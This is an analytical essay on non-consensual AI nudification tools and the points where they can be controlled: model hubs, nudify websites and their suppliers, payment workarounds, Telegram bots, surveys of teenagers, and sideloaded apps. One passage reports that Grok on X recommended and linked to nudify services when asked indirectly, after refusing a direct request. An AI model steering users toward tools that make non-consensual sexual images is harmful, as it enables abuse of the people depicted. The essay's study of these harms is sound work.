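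The argument for leaving models alone is weakest for Spaces, where Hugging Face supplies a working tool to anyone with a browser rather than just storing a file. It can require a filter there without taking the model away from people who download it. Some of the people blocked by the filter would go to a nudify website or learn to run the model themselves, though learning to run it would take more effort than most of them have needed so far.

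A hub could reasonably remove LoRA files of real people when the name or description indicates a sexual purpose, close the accounts of repeat uploaders and check uploads for exact copies of files it has already removed. Hawkins and colleagues would go further and require evidence of consent before a hub hosts any model of a real person. That rule would be simple to apply but would block some satire. General image editors should probably stay available for download, even though seven of the nine that AI Forensics tested could digitally undress a woman, because removing every model that can do this would leave a hub with few good ones.

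When Kilcher uploaded his model, Hugging Face's tiny staff was a fair excuse for slow moderation. By June 2026 its annualized revenue had passed $100 million, and Nvidia has since moved to buy it, but its moderation decisions still look haphazard. In October it removed a model marketed for offensive hacking, left up others with similar descriptions, including some by the same developer, and did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference.

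## The closure of MrDeepFakes and the services outside the stores

Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment companies and stayed open. MrDeepFakes, then the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, closed for good in early May 2025 after losing a supplier. It had more than 650,000 users, who shared videos and advice and paid one another for custom deepfakes. Its closing notice, which Ding and colleagues quote, said that an unnamed "critical service provider" had "terminated service permanently" and that the site had lost too much data to continue.

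The provider's identity and reasons are apparently still unknown. It may have objected to the content, or the site may not have paid its bill. The case is therefore good evidence that a supplier can close such a site, but not that suppliers are willing to.

### Losing a supplier and losing search rank

Google's demotion of MrDeepFakes in 2024 cut its search traffic, but the site stayed open for another year. Regular visitors can reach a site without a search engine, but not once a company that keeps it online withdraws its service. In that case, *s* and *b* in the formula from the first section are both 1 for the site, so the effect on total misuse depends entirely on *d*, the share of users who go elsewhere.

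Nobody has measured *d* for MrDeepFakes, because Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro could not trace its former users on the forums they tracked. There is even less evidence about the sellers.

Other services offer most of what MrDeepFakes did. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) sorted the links that 4chan users shared for making fake nudes. They led to models and guides, websites that make the pictures, file hosts such as Gofile and Catbox where people collect finished work, and less visible spaces away from 4chan. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 43% of the posts it collected from one 4chan board between December 2025 and March 2026 were requests to nudify somebody. Some people who answered such requests advertised pages on Patreon, a site for paying creators.

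A buyer can therefore still find a seller, pay and collect the video, though doing so now takes several services. But 4chan had this kind of trade long before May 2025, so finding it there is not evidence that the sellers moved. The closure also destroyed an archive, which former members could have rebuilt only from their own copies. Nudify websites are easier to replace because they need only a model, a payment page and a web address.

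### What 20 nudify websites sold

*Analyzing the AI Nudification Application Ecosystem* (Gibson, Olszewski and colleagues, 2024) gives the most careful description of these websites. The researchers collected 24 sites from campaign groups' lists and from articles ranking the "top" nudify apps. Four had disappeared by July 2024, when the researchers examined the remaining 20 page by page. They uploaded no photographs, for ethical reasons, so their results describe what the sites advertised.

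Nineteen of the 20 services specialised in undressing women, and nine could also put the person into a sexual scene. Only half mentioned, even in their terms of service, that the person in the picture had to consent, and none checked whether that person had.

The average price on the lowest paid tier was $0.31 per image, and the cheapest site charged $0.06. Eight sites offered a free nude but blurred it or covered it with a large watermark until the customer paid. The one service that used human editors charged $20 per picture, about 65 times the average AI price.

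Sellers also recruited other sellers. Eight sites paid affiliates between 25% and 50% of what their new customers spent. Five sold access to their model for between $20 and $299 through an API, which lets another website send in photographs and get nudes back. The buyer could put its own brand on the service without knowing anything about AI. Closing a supplier could disable several of these rebranded sites at once, whereas closing one of the sites does the supplier little harm.

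Income is harder to establish. In 2025, Indicator estimated that 85 nudify websites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month and might earn up to $36 million a year. The upper figure works out to about 16 cents per monthly visitor, which is believable at the prices Gibson and colleagues found. One large service claims to have paid its affiliates $2.6 million, though Patane could not verify this. If the claim is true and the service never paid more than its advertised maximum of 40%, those affiliates brought in at least $6.5 million in sales.

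Some promoters exploit websites that search engines trust. Between August and October 2025, Patane found advertisements for nudify and AI pornography services in PDF files planted on dozens of university and government websites, including Harvard Business School's. Patane also found that Grok, on X, recommended nudify services and linked to them when users asked which app had made a picture. Grok had refused the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's direct request for a list of such apps, so its safeguard evidently depended on how people asked.

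### The companies that keep the websites running

In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found 181 websites that could make sexual images from a photograph of a real person. Together they averaged 40.1 million unique visitors a month, though this figure probably counts people who used several sites more than once. The institute then checked which companies provided services to the sites.

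| Company | What it supplies | Sites, out of 181 |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Delivery of pages and protection from attacks | 104 (58%) |
| Google | Tag Manager, which manages tracking code | 93 (51%) |
| Namecheap | Registration of the web address | 65 (36%) |
| Vercel | Hosting | 28 (16%) |

The institute stresses that these are ordinary commercial suppliers that may not know what their customers do. But Indicator named Amazon, Cloudflare and Google in its audit of 85 sites in 2025, so at least some of the suppliers almost certainly know about the problem.

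The suppliers differ in how much they could disrupt a site by withdrawing their services. If Google withdrew Tag Manager, a site would lose some marketing data but keep running. If Cloudflare withdrew, the site would be slower and more exposed to attack until it found a replacement. The institute warns that most of these sites use software that lets them switch suppliers quickly, so one company acting alone might achieve little.

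Losing the web address might hurt the largest sites more. More than half of the visits to the ten biggest came from people who typed the address or used a bookmark. If Namecheap suspended a site's address, the operator could buy another within minutes, but many regular customers would not know the new one, and the new site would start with no search rank. Operators seem to have prepared for this. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups of web addresses that appeared to share an operator. A registrar would have to suspend a whole group at once, which is difficult because 80% of the 181 sites have hidden ownership records.

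Sign-in is a weaker point of control. Users could sign in with Google accounts on 12 of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied and on 53 of the 85 in Indicator's later audit, or about 60% both times. The samples differ, but there is no sign that Google had withdrawn the service on a large scale. Google would lose very little by withdrawing it, but the effect would also be fairly small, because most sites accept an email address and four of the 20 required no account.

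Payment companies have more power over customers than over operators. Of the 20 sites Gibson and colleagues studied, 17 took cryptocurrency, including five that took only cryptocurrency. Eight took PayPal and seven took credit cards. Four gave a discount of 10% to 20% for paying in cryptocurrency, which suggests that their operators would rather not depend on card companies. But many customers, especially teenagers, have no cryptocurrency, and a site that can't take cards will lose some of them.

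Operators have found ways to keep payment as convenient as using a card. Some sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue examined had an ordinary "pay by card" button that sent the money through a cryptocurrency company, so the bank might not see what the customer was buying. One site with more than a million monthly visitors used a public Google form to recruit "dealers", who accepted customers' money in their own accounts on Venmo, Cash App and similar services and passed it on, for advertised earnings of $1,000 to $5,000 a month. Google could easily take down the form, although Venmo would have trouble spotting the payments.

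### Telegram bots and Telegram Stars

Some Telegram bots, which are automated accounts inside the messaging app, turn a photograph that a user sends them into a nude. Anyone who already has Telegram can use them without installing anything. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified at least 36 such bots and two public channels for sharing the images, each with about 74,000 members. It could not see private groups, so the real numbers are certainly higher.

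Telegram's rules prohibit illegal pornography in public bots and channels. The institute cites a 2024 WIRED investigation that found Telegram seemed to remove nudify bots only after journalists pointed them out, and that new ones soon appeared. Bots often tell users in advance where to find a backup. Nobody outside the company can say whether it is keeping up with new bots without knowing how many it removes and how long each one lasts.

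Apple and Google have some influence over these services. Many of the bots accept Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy inside the Telegram app through Apple's or Google's payment system. At least four of the 28 websites also accept Stars. The stores have removed many nudify apps, but they still process payments that customers can spend on the same service inside Telegram. Removing Telegram would be disproportionate, since most of its users have nothing to do with nudify bots. But Apple and Google could reasonably require Telegram to stop paying out Stars to the bots' owners, who would then have to persuade customers to use cryptocurrency.

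### What the surveys of teenagers can support

Chad Steel's survey of American teenagers supports his argument that many of them already know direct routes to nudify services. *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents* (Steel, 2026) found that 55.3% had made at least one image with a nudification tool, and 36.3% said somebody had made such an image of them without their consent.

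Two other surveys found much less use.

| | Steel | Thorn | Common Sense Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | January 2025 | September–October 2024 | November–December 2025 |
| Sample | 557, aged 13–17 | 1,200, aged 13–20 | 1,314, aged 13–17 |
| What they had made | Nudes, with a nudification tool | Deepfake nudes of somebody else | Any AI sexual content |
| Share who had made it | 55% | 2% | 8% |

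Different definitions explain some of the gap. Steel's 55% is the share who had made a nude of *themselves*, which Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) did not count. But Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) still found 8% ten months after Steel's survey, even though its much broader definition included fictional characters and people in revealing clothes.

Steel's sample is the most likely reason. The survey company showed the consent form to 9,098 parents, who could read the questions first, and only 967 agreed. Of the 936 teenagers who then agreed to take part, 264 gave an age outside the range of 13 to 17, although the company had invited them as being in that range, which raises concerns about who was answering. Common Sense Media also relied on volunteers from online panels, and teenagers may hide such behaviour in any survey, so 8% could be too low, but 55% is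 very probably far too high.

The survey also doesn't test Steel's argument about direct routes, because the paper reports no question about how the teenagers found the tools. His view is the informed opinion of a digital forensics researcher, and Purnell presents it that way.

Thorn, an American nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, asked young people who had made a deepfake nude of somebody else where they got the tool, and 70% said they had downloaded it from an app store. They had learned about the tools through social media (71%), search engines (53%) and links somebody sent them (25%), and could choose more than one answer. The 70% figure seems to contradict Steel, but only 24 people answered. Even if they were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 52% to 88%. Some also named general programs such as Photoshop and Canva, so not every download was a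 nudify app. They answered in autumn 2024, before the stores' removals of 2026.

Direct visits are the largest source of traffic for the biggest nudify sites, which gives Steel's argument some support. But these figures count visits rather than people, so a regular customer who returns 20 times adds 20 direct visits, while someone who finds the site through Google and never returns adds one search visit. Even the regular customer had to learn the address somewhere. Traffic data therefore can't show how people first find a tool, which matters most to a store that hopes to prevent new users.

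Most offenders are probably interface-bound users, who would not run a model at home. This is the usual reply to Steel, but such users can still switch to a website when Apple removes an app, which weakens the reply. Gibson and colleagues emphasise that the websites require no technical skill, and a boy who can't install Stable Diffusion can easily open one in his phone's browser. Only two of the 163 websites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could reach from Britain checked users' ages, although British law has required age checks for online pornography since July 2025.

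Steel is therefore probably right about teenagers who already use these services, for whom *d* must be high. Removing apps should work better on those who have never looked for a nudify tool but might come across one while browsing face-swapping apps. Nobody knows how large each group is. A survey asking a few hundred users where they *first* found a tool, and what they did when it disappeared, would be more informative than another count of downloads.

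### Apps from outside the official stores

People can also install apps that never went through Apple's or Google's store. Apple long prevented this for ordinary iPhone users, but the European Union's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, forced it to allow rival app stores there from March 2024. Apple still checks those apps for malware and obvious deception, a process called notarisation, but it can't apply its App Store ban on pornography to them. In February 2025 a rival store, AltStore PAL, released a pornography app called Hot Tub for European iPhones, over Apple's objections.

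Hot Tub, which is not a nudify app, shows that Apple's content rules no longer cover every iPhone app in Europe. The European ban on AI systems that make intimate deepfakes still applies to developers whichever store they use. Rival stores also have far fewer customers than the App Store, and a seller who wants to avoid Apple's reviewers can reach more people with a website.

Android has always let users install apps from other sources. In August 2025 Google announced that it would restrict this by requiring developers to verify their identity, even if they don't use Google Play. It planned to start in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand in September 2026 and expand to other countries from 2027. Where the rule applies, Android phones with Google's services would block ordinary installation of apps from unverified developers.

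The strongest objections came from F-Droid, a store for free and open-source Android apps, which argued that it could not make its volunteer developers register with Google and that the rule could end the project. Critics also fear giving one company a veto over software outside its own store, and point out that some developers have good reasons to stay anonymous, such as those who write tools for dissidents. In November 2025 Google promised a way for experienced users to install unverified apps after several warnings. That meets part of the objection, but it also means that anyone willing to follow the instructions could still install such apps.

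YouTube tutorials that Patane found already gave such instructions, sending viewers to websites that offered modified iPhone and Android apps, including one called "Undress AI." Patane did not test the apps, and some may have been scams.

Developer verification would make it riskier to distribute a nudify app this way, because Google could block everything from the same account. But it checks the developer's identity without checking what the app does, and sellers like the KeLing network, whose advertisements ran under false payer names, would probably try to register under false names too. It also has no effect on websites or Telegram bots, which people can use without installing a new app. Its benefit against nudify tools seems too small to justify the harm it could do to F-Droid.
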